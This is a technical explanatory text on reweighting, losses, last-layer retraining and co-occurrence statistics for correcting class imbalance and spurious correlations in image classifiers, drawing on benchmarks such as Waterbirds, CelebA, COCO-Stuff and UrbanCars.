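The maximum-margin classifier can also perform poorly. Wang and colleagues study two classes in a space with far more dimensions than samples. They prove that when the classes are severely imbalanced, this classifier almost ignores the rare class and gets at least one in eight predictions wrong on a balanced test set.

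### Early stopping

If weights mainly act early in training, it makes sense to stop early. In an experiment in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), weighting helped a network learn to distinguish rare classes sooner. They trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 samples each for two of the digits and 10 each for the other two. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it only separated the two rare digits at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions by step 70.

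To explain this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a model so small that they can solve it. It replaces the network's features with one freely adjustable vector per sample, puts a linear classifier on top, and trains both with squared loss. Training then splits into separate distinctions between classes, and the time it takes to learn the i-th distinction is

$$T_i \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_i \lambda_i}$$

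The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the table of training labels, and is larger for distinctions that are based on more samples. The effective weight $\lambda_i$ is an average of the weights of the samples involved. The table shows these values for two common classes that are ten times as large as two rare ones. Each sample's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its class size, the weighting that Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse.

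| Distinction | σ | Learning time, equal weights | λ | Learning time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Between the rare classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the model takes 3.2 times as long to learn the slowest distinction as the fastest. Up-weighting reduces this to only 13% longer, and never more than 41% longer, however large the imbalance. Both versions end in the same state because both can fit the labels perfectly.

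In real fine-tuning (further training of a network that has already learned from other data), training too long can cancel the benefit and even do harm. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced only the classes, not the groups, so they didn't need bias labels. They trained a modern image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, until the training loss was close to zero. For CelebA this took about three times the usual number of steps.

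On CelebA and CivilComments, where the larger class is 5.7 and 7.9 times the size of the smaller, both reweighting and resampling made worst-group accuracy fall as training went on, until it was no better than without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men, because resampling repeats these samples so often and reweighting gives them so much influence. Stopping training early, at the right moment, seemed to prevent this. But finding that moment usually requires a validation set with bias labels, which class balancing was supposed to make unnecessary.

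Discarding samples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it removes most of the landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried discarding only some of the larger class at random, then resampling to balance what remains. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this gave the best worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse, but discarding alone worked better.

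### Penalties and losses that preserve the weights

Because the cut in the margin is (log w)/r, a second possible remedy is to stop r from growing. L2 regularization does this by adding a penalty for large parameters to the loss. For a weight of 21.4, log w is 3.06, so the cut is 0.31 if the penalty holds r at 10 and 0.03 if r reaches 100. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, didn't help. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, helped somewhat, for reasons that remain unclear.

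Byrd and Lipton are dissatisfied with L2 regularization as a solution. It makes the influence of a sample's weight depend on the strength of the penalty, which people normally choose for other reasons, and there is no formula for the strength at which a sample with a weight of 21 counts 21 times as much as one with a weight of 1.

Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replace it, for large margins, with a loss that falls off like $1/m^\alpha$. Ignoring a constant offset that stops mattering as r grows, the weighted loss is then

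$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{(r\,m_i(u))^\alpha} = \frac{1}{r^\alpha}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i(u)^\alpha}$$

The length r is now a common factor, so it doesn't affect which direction is best, and the weights keep their effect however long training lasts. With α = 1, the boundary in the two-bird example settles at −0.47. The waterbird's margin ends up 2.8 times the landbird's (the cube root of 21.4).

The cube root also appears in Wang and colleagues' main theorem. If one class is τ times as large as the other, the theorem gives the rare class a weight of about τ³, whereas the standard formula gives it a weight of τ. At an imbalance of ten to one, the weight is about 1,000 instead of 10.

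In one experiment with a bias cue, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 2% of the CelebA hair-colour data, in which the smallest of the four groups had 33 pictures. They kept training it after it classified every training picture correctly. Group weights made little difference with cross-entropy, but with the new loss they improved accuracy on a group-balanced test set, and squaring the weights improved it further. Across this experiment and one on cats and dogs, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9%. With early stopping, both losses did better, and on CelebA the gap between them was no longer statistically significant. The new loss may therefore add little for a developer who is willing to stop training early.

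In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) keep the exponential loss but move the weight inside the exponent, so that a sample from group $g$ with margin $m_i$ has the loss $e^{-f_g m_i}$. Each sample then needs a margin of at least $1/f_g$, up to a common scale, and longer training doesn't undo this. On a version of CIFAR-10 with five of the ten classes cut to a hundredth of their size, setting $f_g$ proportional to the square root of the class size raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2%. They also found that the best values of $f_g$ differ between class imbalance and spurious correlations, so developers can't simply reuse the square-root rule for groups.

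### Retraining the last layer

The methods above act on the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first asked whether that is necessary. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, then tested it on the original pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original pictures and 93.7% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even when every training picture showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, the network reached 94% on grey, though only 38.4% on the original pictures.

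So the network could recognise the birds all along, but its output followed the background when the two disagreed. If the features contain both the bird and the background, refitting the final linear layer alone may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced DFR for this purpose. With group-balanced data from the validation sets, they obtained these worst-group accuracies, with average accuracy in brackets:

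| | ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) |

These networks were all pretrained on other data, so they may have learned features of birds before training on Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the bias cue, and the bottom half showed a harder image that determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. But a new linear classifier could still predict the label from their features with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing.

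Last-layer retraining did much worse when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. At correlations of 99% and 95%, it succeeded on all three versions. It is therefore least reliable when the bias cue is far simpler than the task cue and there are no off-diagonal samples.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical example of this. The task cue is whether two inputs differ, which no linear classifier can compute, and the bias cue is a linear feature. As a two-layer network trains, the bias cue competes with the task cue and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the bias cue always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. If the features barely contain the task cue, refitting the last layer can't recover it.

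Retraining only the last layer can also fall short when the features are good. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Researchers were puzzled that last-layer retraining sometimes helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the refitted layer benefited from approaching the maximum margin, but their experiments didn't support this. When they varied the group balance of both datasets while keeping their sizes fixed, retraining clearly outperformed ERM only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They conclude that the earlier successes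 came mainly from hidden improvements in balance, such as using Waterbirds' more balanced validation set.

Hill and colleagues also found that last-layer retraining can repair some of the damage from poor class balancing. On CelebA, reweighting the classes while training the whole network gave very low worst-group accuracy. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes raised it to about the level of the best class-balanced network. They attribute this to keeping the features fixed, which avoids the instability of training the whole network.

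### The best weight when data are limited

Last-layer retraining also gives weights a better chance to work. The layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit all the held-out samples, and the weights then have a lasting effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out how large they should be. They assume that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, that training uses squared loss, and that the aim is the lowest error on the worse of two classes. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and δ the number of features d divided by the number of samples n. The best weight for the rare class, relative to a weight of 1 for the common class, is

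$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

The first term is the standard weight, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. With one feature for every five samples, δ is 0.2 and the second term is 3 × 0.2/(0.4 − 0.2) = 3, so the best weight is 7.

The formula becomes easier to interpret with $n_-$ and $n_+$ for the numbers of common and rare samples:

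$$\tilde\rho = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}$$

This is the ratio of class sizes after subtracting half the number of features from each. With 800 common samples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the ratio is 700/100 = 7. If the number of rare samples is at most half the number of features, no finite weight can make the two error rates equal, and a larger weight is always better for the rare class.

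With few training samples, the best weight is thus larger here, whereas the formula of Holstege and colleagues gives a smaller one. The results differ because Holstege and colleagues minimise the average error under the target proportions, including the noise that large weights cause, while Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worse class. In the latter setting, the classifier fits the heavily weighted rare samples more closely than it will fit new samples of the same class, so the rare class looks easier in training than it is. The extra weight compensates for this.

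The gain over the standard weight can be small. For clouds whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, Stromberg and colleagues' equations give error rates of 5.65% on the rare class and 4.1% on the common class with the standard weight of 4, and 5.5% on both with a weight of 7. Both weights do much better than discarding common samples until the classes are equal in size, which gives 9.1% on both. But Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding works better for networks that can fit every training picture. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, likewise prefer reweighting for models with fewer parameters than samples and discarding for models with more.

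On real data, the number of features is hard to determine because many of them carry almost no information. Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions needed to explain 99% of the variation, which leaves three for a CelebA task about straight hair. With 20 samples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight did much better on the worse class. The formula didn't predict the best weight exactly, and with 1,000 samples the best weight also differed from the standard one.

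Both this formula and the learning times of Zhao and Thrampoulidis concern class weights. The maximum-margin argument applies to any positive sample weights, so it also covers groups. The learning-time model applies to groups only by analogy, because it replaces the pictures with free vectors and so has no background that a network could learn instead of the bird. Stromberg and colleagues write that their framework can accommodate group weights, but they derive the formula only for classes. In their setting, correcting the imbalance mostly means shifting the boundary towards the common class. With a spurious correlation, the boundary also has to turn so that the score depends less on the background, and the formula doesn't give the weight needed for this.

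*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) does analyse groups, for linear classifiers with more features than samples. The adjustment it studies sets a higher target score for off-diagonal samples. Like the method of Lu and colleagues, this still affects the classifier when it fits the training data perfectly. Lai and Muthukumar prove that a larger adjustment lowers the worst-group error but raises the average error. In a simulation with 190 on-diagonal and 10 off-diagonal samples, increasing the adjustment lowered the worst-group error until the target scores were inversely proportional to the group sizes. Beyond that, the on-diagonal samples became the worst group.

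## What co-occurrence counts reveal and what they miss

Waterbirds has one label and one bias cue per picture, so a table with four cells describes it. Ordinary photographs show more things at once. COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels for surroundings such as snow and road, has 171 categories, and one picture may show skis, a person, snow and a building. Any of these could be a bias cue for any other, so the pictures can't be sorted by whether they fall on a single diagonal. For such datasets, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest counting how often each pair of labels occurs together and giving large weights to pictures with very unlikely combinations.

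### From lists of labels to weights

Put the labels in a table X with one row per picture and one column per category, and write 1 where the picture has the label and 0 where it doesn't. The co-occurrence matrix is then

$$C = X^\top X, \qquad C_{jk} = \sum_i X_{ij} X_{ik}$$

The entry $C_{jk}$ is the number of pictures with both labels, and the diagonal entry $C_{jj}$ is the number with label j.

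Skis appear in 2,209 of the 82,783 training pictures in COCO-Stuff, 2,180 times with a person and 29 times without. (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, give 2,209 as the number of pictures with both. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the work from scratch and found that 2,209 is the total.)

The simplest score is the conditional frequency, the share of ski pictures that also show a person: 2,180/2,209, or 98.7%. Its weakness is that common labels score high with everything. A person appears in 66% of the pictures with a wine glass, but if people were in half of all pictures anyway, that would be only a mild association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the joint frequency with what independence would give:

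$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

PMI is zero for independent labels, positive for labels that occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative for labels that occur together less often. It is the negative logarithm of the independence weight, so $w(a,b) = e^{-\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)}$.

Suppose people appear in half of all pictures. The PMI of skis with a person is log(0.987/0.5), or 0.68, and the PMI of skis without a person is log(0.0131/0.5), or −3.64. Pictures of skis therefore get a weight of 0.51 if they include a person and 38 if they don't. Pictures without skis have weights within 3% of 1, because skis are rare.

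The two PMI values differ greatly in size, and the negative one exposes the problem. PMI between skis and people can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even if every ski picture showed a person. A companion that appears in 1% of all pictures and 10% of ski pictures would score 2.3. Ranking pairs by PMI alone would therefore put this weak companion far above people. Ranking by how unlikely the companion is to be absent avoids this.

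A picture with many labels has many such scores, and the developer has to decide where the weight goes. Weighting the whole picture would also amplify whatever it teaches about trees and buildings. But the loss in multi-label training is a sum of one term per category, so the developer can put the weight on the skis term alone:

$$L_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}$$

A weight of 38 on 29 pictures is also noisy. By the formula for effective sample size, the 2,209 ski pictures would count like about 114. Singh and colleagues use a gentler weight, the square root of the ratio between the two counts:

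$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{n(\text{object with companion})}{n(\text{object alone})}}$$

For skis, α is √(2,180/29), or 8.7, which raises the 29 pictures' share of the total weight of ski pictures from 1.3% to 10%. Singh and colleagues also set a minimum α of 3 for COCO-Stuff. According to Kim and colleagues, the formula gives less than 3 for 13 of the 20 pairs in the experiment, so α was 3 for most pairs.

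### A measure that also uses the model

Singh and colleagues didn't choose those 20 pairs from counts alone. They trained an ordinary classifier on 80% of the training pictures and then looked at its scores on the other 20%. For an object b and a possible companion z, they compared the classifier's average score for b in pictures with and without z:

$$\mathrm{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average score for } b \text{ when } b \text{ and } z \text{ are both present}}{\text{average score for } b \text{ when } b \text{ is present without } z}$$

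The ratio for skis and people was 2.28, so the classifier's average score for skis was more than twice as high when a person was also present. The measure is directional, since a person can raise the score for skis without skis raising the score for a person. Singh and colleagues used co-occurrence counts as a filter, considering only companions that appear in at least 20% of the object's pictures. For each object, they took the companion with the highest ratio, then kept the 20 objects with the highest ratios.

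Comparing a classifier's scores on pictures of an object with and without its usual context measures learned bias more directly than any co-occurrence count, but it isn't a counterfactual test, because the pictures can differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without people appear from more varied angles than skateboards with people. A classifier that ignored people could still give lower scores to skateboards without people because they are harder to recognise.

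They then tried several remedies on the 20 objects. The table shows mean average precision, in percent, from the original experiments and the replication by Kim and colleagues.

| Training method | Alone, Singh | Alone, Kim | With companion, Singh | With companion, Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Weight of 10 when the object is alone | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
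| Discard pictures with both | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |

Singh and colleagues' own method, feature splitting, divides the network's final features into two halves. When an object appears without its companion, the method replaces one half with a recent average and blocks updates to that half, so that only the other half learns from the picture. It also applies the weight α. In 2020 this looked like the best compromise, since a flat weight of 10 helped more with lone objects but lowered the score by about five points when the companion was present.

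Kim and colleagues also tested the two parts of feature splitting separately and found that only the combination helped. The weights α without the split gave 24.0% on lone objects, almost the same as ordinary training, and the split without the weights gave 23.6%. The effect of the flat weight of 10 varied by dataset. On DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, it raised recall for lone attributes from 7.0% to 29.5%, but on Animals with Attributes it raised average precision only from 19.5% to 20.0%.

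The gap between the "alone" and "with companion" columns overstates how much the classifier relies on companions. The test set has 984 pictures of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of ski pictures of either kind and wrongly flags 20 pictures without skis. Its precision is 98% when the ski pictures include people and 29% when they don't, only because there are so few pictures of skis alone. The reported figures for skis were 91.5% and 2.8%. Feature splitting raised the second figure to 27.0%. That comparison is fairer because it uses the same nine pictures, though nine is a small sample.

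### Similar counts, different biases

If counts were a good guide to learned bias, pairs with similar counts would have similar bias ratios. Kim and colleagues list both for all 20 pairs, and these are six of them:

| Object and companion | Pictures together | Object alone | Bias ratio, Singh | Bias ratio, Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket, person | 2,336 | 24 | 4.15 | 1.26 |
| Baseball glove, person | 1,834 | 19 | 339.15 | 31.32 |
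| Skis, person | 2,180 | 29 | 2.28 | 2.21 |
| Skateboard, person | 2,473 | 38 | 7.36 | 3.41 |
| Toaster, ceiling | 60 | 91 | 3.70 | 1.98 |
| Hair drier, towel | 54 | 74 | 4.00 | 3.49 |

Tennis rackets and baseball gloves each appear with a person 99% of the time, so α is 9.9 for one and 9.8 for the other. But their bias ratios differ by a factor of 82 in the original model and 25 in the replication. Hair driers appear with a towel in less than half of their pictures, yet their bias ratio is higher than that of skis in both models. The bias ratio for tennis rackets also differs between the two models, although they had the same dataset and network design.

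Some of this is noise. A fifth of 19 pictures is about four, so the ratio for baseball gloves depends on very few lone gloves. But the test results show a similar spread. Ordinary training reached an average precision of 53.5% on lone tennis rackets and 2.8% on lone skis, measured on ten and nine test pictures respectively. In the counts, rackets are more closely tied to people than skis are, yet the classifier did much better on lone rackets.

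Counts also can't show which of several co-occurring objects a model relies on. Skis, for example, appear with both people and snow. The object with the highest ratio for skis was a person in Singh and colleagues' model but snow in the replication, at 2.22 against 2.21 for a person. For toasters it was a ceiling in one model and an oven in the other, and for hair driers a towel and a sink. A picture of skis on snow with no people is atypical for a model that relies on people but typical for one that relies on snow, and up-weighting it can make the second model's bias worse.

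Co-occurrence counts sometimes cannot show which attribute is most strongly associated with another. Animals with Attributes labels each species rather than each picture, so all pictures of a species have the same attributes. Kim and colleagues found that, as a result, several attributes tied exactly for the strongest co-occurrence with another attribute.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses a more direct test than counting co-occurrences. It removes the co-occurring object from the image and measures how often the model's prediction changes. The paper concludes that a correlation is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a model to learn a spurious pattern.

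### Predictive cues and easy cues

One reason for the mismatch is that networks learn some cues more easily than others, as Scimeca and colleagues saw with colour and shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A table of counts can show predictivity but not availability.

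To vary the two independently, they generate artificial data from a core cue $z_c$ and a shortcut cue $z_s$. Each is a number whose sign matches the label with a chosen probability. They then hide both numbers in a list of 100 inputs:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s \mathbf{w}_s + \alpha_c z_c \mathbf{w}_c$$

The vectors $\mathbf{w}_s$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$ are random directions of length 1, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the strength of each cue. Changing these factors doesn't change how often either cue agrees with the label, so every count stays the same. An ideal classifier wouldn't be affected either, because it could rescale the inputs.

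When both cues were right 90% of the time, real networks relied more on the stronger signal. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core cue, they relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even when it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and linear models had little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derive the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero). Let $a_i$ be the amplification of cue i, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. The difference in the network's sensitivity to the two cues has the same sign as

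$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The cue with the larger product of amplification and μ has more influence. μ is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the less accurate cue has more influence once its amplification is about five times as large as the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size. The same analysis shows no bias toward the more available cue in a linear network.

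The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and made the circle larger. A ResNet-18 (a small standard image network) then relied too much on the circle even when the square was more predictive. On Waterbirds, they made the background less available by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on off-diagonal images. None of these changes alters the label-by-background table, so weights computed from that table would have stayed the same.

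*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that counts can affect which samples a network learns first. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one sample changes a network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns at different speeds, and each pattern's speed is proportional to its eigenvalue. For a linear network and data that form clusters, Lim and colleagues prove that larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres lie at similar distances from zero. Such a network therefore learns the more numerous on-diagonal samples first.

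Cluster size also affects the finished network. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and training uses squared loss, the influence of a cluster's direction on the output is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data and another has 5%, both at distance 1. If σ² is 1, the large cluster has 6.5 times the influence of the small one. If σ² is 0.01, it has only 1.2 times the influence. Datasets with the same counts can therefore produce a strong bias or almost none, depending on the variance within clusters, which the counts don't measure.

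Lim and colleagues then measured availability in real networks as the degree to which a labelling matches the patterns learned fastest. They put a patch in the corner of 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven, its availability rose, although the counts stayed the same. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labelling was less predictive than the true labels but more available. However, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labelling by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so this result is less independent than it sounds.

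### Cues that nobody labels

A co-occurrence matrix has columns only for labelled categories, so the blue border strips that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in aeroplane pictures had no column. Some cues are even harder to notice. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examines 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It tests whether a linear classifier can tell from these numbers how the picture was taken or processed.

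The way a picture was processed could often be predicted from an image encoder's output. For encoders trained to match pictures with captions, accuracy in identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used could exceed 80%. Ramos and colleagues also tried to predict the camera's manufacturer after covering the middle 95% of each picture, which left hardly any content. Every encoder of this type exceeded 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. These traces also affected predictions about a picture's content, helping when pictures of the same class had been processed the same way and hurting when pictures of other classes had.

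*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, those about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. In ImageNet, compression settings differ slightly between classes. Stojnić and colleagues measure this association with Cramér's V, which is computed from a table of counts and runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect association. The standard version of ImageNet had a value of only 0.047.

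To test whether such correlations matter, they recompressed ImageNet. They assigned each class its own compression setting, applied it to a chosen share of that class's pictures, and gave the rest random settings. As the share increased, a ResNet-50 trained on the pictures relied more on compression to recognise objects. When compression was uncorrelated with class, the model's features revealed almost nothing about compression, less than after training on the original ImageNet.

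The networks trained on data where compression correlated strongly with class also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, neither of which Stojnić and colleagues had linked to the classes. They infer that the networks had learned to attend to low-level traces in general. Counting how often each resizing setting occurred with each class would not have revealed this.

Some cues can be counted without annotation by anyone who thinks of them. A JPEG file, for example, contains its compression settings. Camera settings are harder to recover because most datasets don't include them. In the captioned collection of roughly two billion pictures, about 40 million still had them.

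### Combinations of cues

Pairwise counts can also miss a bias that depends on two cues at once. In a set of 400 pictures, 100 might show a table and a person, 100 only a table, 100 only a person, and 100 neither. If a cup appears in every picture with just one of the two and in no others, then half of the pictures with a table have a cup, and so do half of those without. The same holds for people. Every pairwise PMI is zero and every weight is 1, yet the table and the person together predict the cup perfectly, and a neural network could learn this rule.

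Counting triples would reveal it, but many triples would have too few pictures for a stable weight. With 171 categories there are 14,535 pairs and 818,805 triples, about ten triples for every training picture in COCO-Stuff. Singh and colleagues work only with pairs and leave richer relationships to future research.

### Counts as a starting point

Counts are still useful, mainly because they take little compute. Once the labels exist, an ordinary processor can compute the matrix without a trained model. Singh and colleagues' bias ratio needs a trained classifier first, and Kim and colleagues report that each of 100 passes through COCO-Stuff took 12.9 minutes, or about 21 hours in total on one graphics card. Counts can also narrow the search, as in Singh and colleagues' 20% filter.

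Other things being equal, a strong correlation is likely to matter more than a weak one. Stojnić and colleagues showed this directly for one cue in their recompression experiment, and they found a similar pattern with camera settings. They trained networks on three equally large sets of captioned pictures, and camera differences hurt recognition most in the networks trained on the set with the strongest link between topic and camera settings. Counts are therefore more useful for comparing one cue at different strengths than for comparing two cues that differ in how easily a network learns them.

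A developer who starts from counts has reason to keep the weights moderate, since any of them may correct for a bias the model doesn't have. The labels must also be complete, because if annotators overlooked a skier, an ordinary picture would be counted among the 29 rare ones. Mucsányi and colleagues call co-occurrence statistics useful for initial weights but "only coarse proxies", and recommend setting later weights after training, based on the biases the model has learned.

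## Correcting the wrong bias, or one of several

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the risk of weights based on counts with the task of detecting cats in a dataset of cats, dogs and humans. If most cats appear with humans, a developer working from counts might give a large weight to a picture of a cat with a dog, because it looks atypical. As with the pictures of skis on snow, the effect depends on the model, because the weight counteracts a bias towards humans but strengthens one towards dogs.

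The textbook gives no numbers, but a made-up dataset of 1,000 pictures shows the effect:

| | Human only | Dog only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| No cat | 100 | 20 | 380 |

Humans and dogs both predict cats here. Giving the 60 cat-and-dog pictures a weight of 5 makes them count as 300. Among pictures without a human, the share of cats rises from 0.20 (100/500) to 0.46 (340/740). It stays at 0.80 among pictures with a human, so the human cue becomes weaker. But among pictures with a dog, the share of cats rises from 0.75 (60/80) to 0.94 (300/320), so the reweighted data further encourages a model to rely on dogs.

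A more careful choice of weight doesn't solve this. Independence weighting for the human cue gives a weight of 2.5 to pictures with a cat or a human but not both, and 0.625 to all others. The share of cats is then exactly 0.50 with or without a human, so the human cue is gone. But the dog cue is stronger than before, because the share of cats is 0.92 among pictures with a dog and falls from 0.48 to 0.42 among pictures without one.

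A developer with labels for both cues would instead give the cat-and-dog pictures less weight than average. Independence weighting across all three columns gives each of those pictures a weight of 0.67. It gives the largest weight, 5.25, to pictures of cats alone.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

In the cat dataset, dogs appear only in pictures without humans, so weights that correct one cue also shift the other. Fixing one bias can increase the errors from another even when the two cues aren't linked in this way. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Meta and the University of Rochester, named the effect after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

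*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduces UrbanCars, an image dataset for studying multiple biases. It has two bias cues, the background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car's class 95% of the time, independently of the other. The paper's supplement gives 4,000 training pictures per class. At these rates, both cues match the class in about 3,610 pictures, only the object matches in 190, only the background matches in 190, and neither matches in 10.

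The researchers trained a ResNet-50 by ERM and compared its accuracy in each situation with its average accuracy of 97.6% on data like the training set. They then tried methods that use bias labels, sometimes supplying labels for only one of the two cues. The table shows the differences from average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Bias labels in training | Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
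|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | DFR | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

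Given labels for only one cue, every method reduced errors from that cue but increased errors from the other. Subsampling by object labels made the background gap almost four times as large. When both cues were wrong (last column), however, all six models trained with labels for one cue did better than ERM.

Using labels for both cues largely solved the problem, but average accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because subsampling the eight groups down to the size of the smallest left about 80 of the 8,000 pictures.

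Methods that guess the bias labels had the same trouble. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly and then gives more weight to the pictures that model got wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation pictures and the second object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT's results therefore depended on when the first model stopped training. Stopping after one pass reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points and widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two passes widened the background gap to 23.3 and reduced the object gap to 5.3. In 2026, Alavi reran JTT on a rebuilt UrbanCars with a one-pass first model, and again the background gap shrank, from 8.3 points to 1.2, while the object gap grew from 10.1 to 16.4.

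The 2023 team also found a bias cue that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When the researchers put a transparent watermark on every validation picture, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it now labelled some pictures of other things as cartons. Across the models they tested, accuracy dropped by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP, a model trained to match web pictures with captions, lost only 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points with the watermark.

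ImageNet also has texture and background biases, and the researchers report that reducing one bias there increased another. This evidence is much weaker than that from UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

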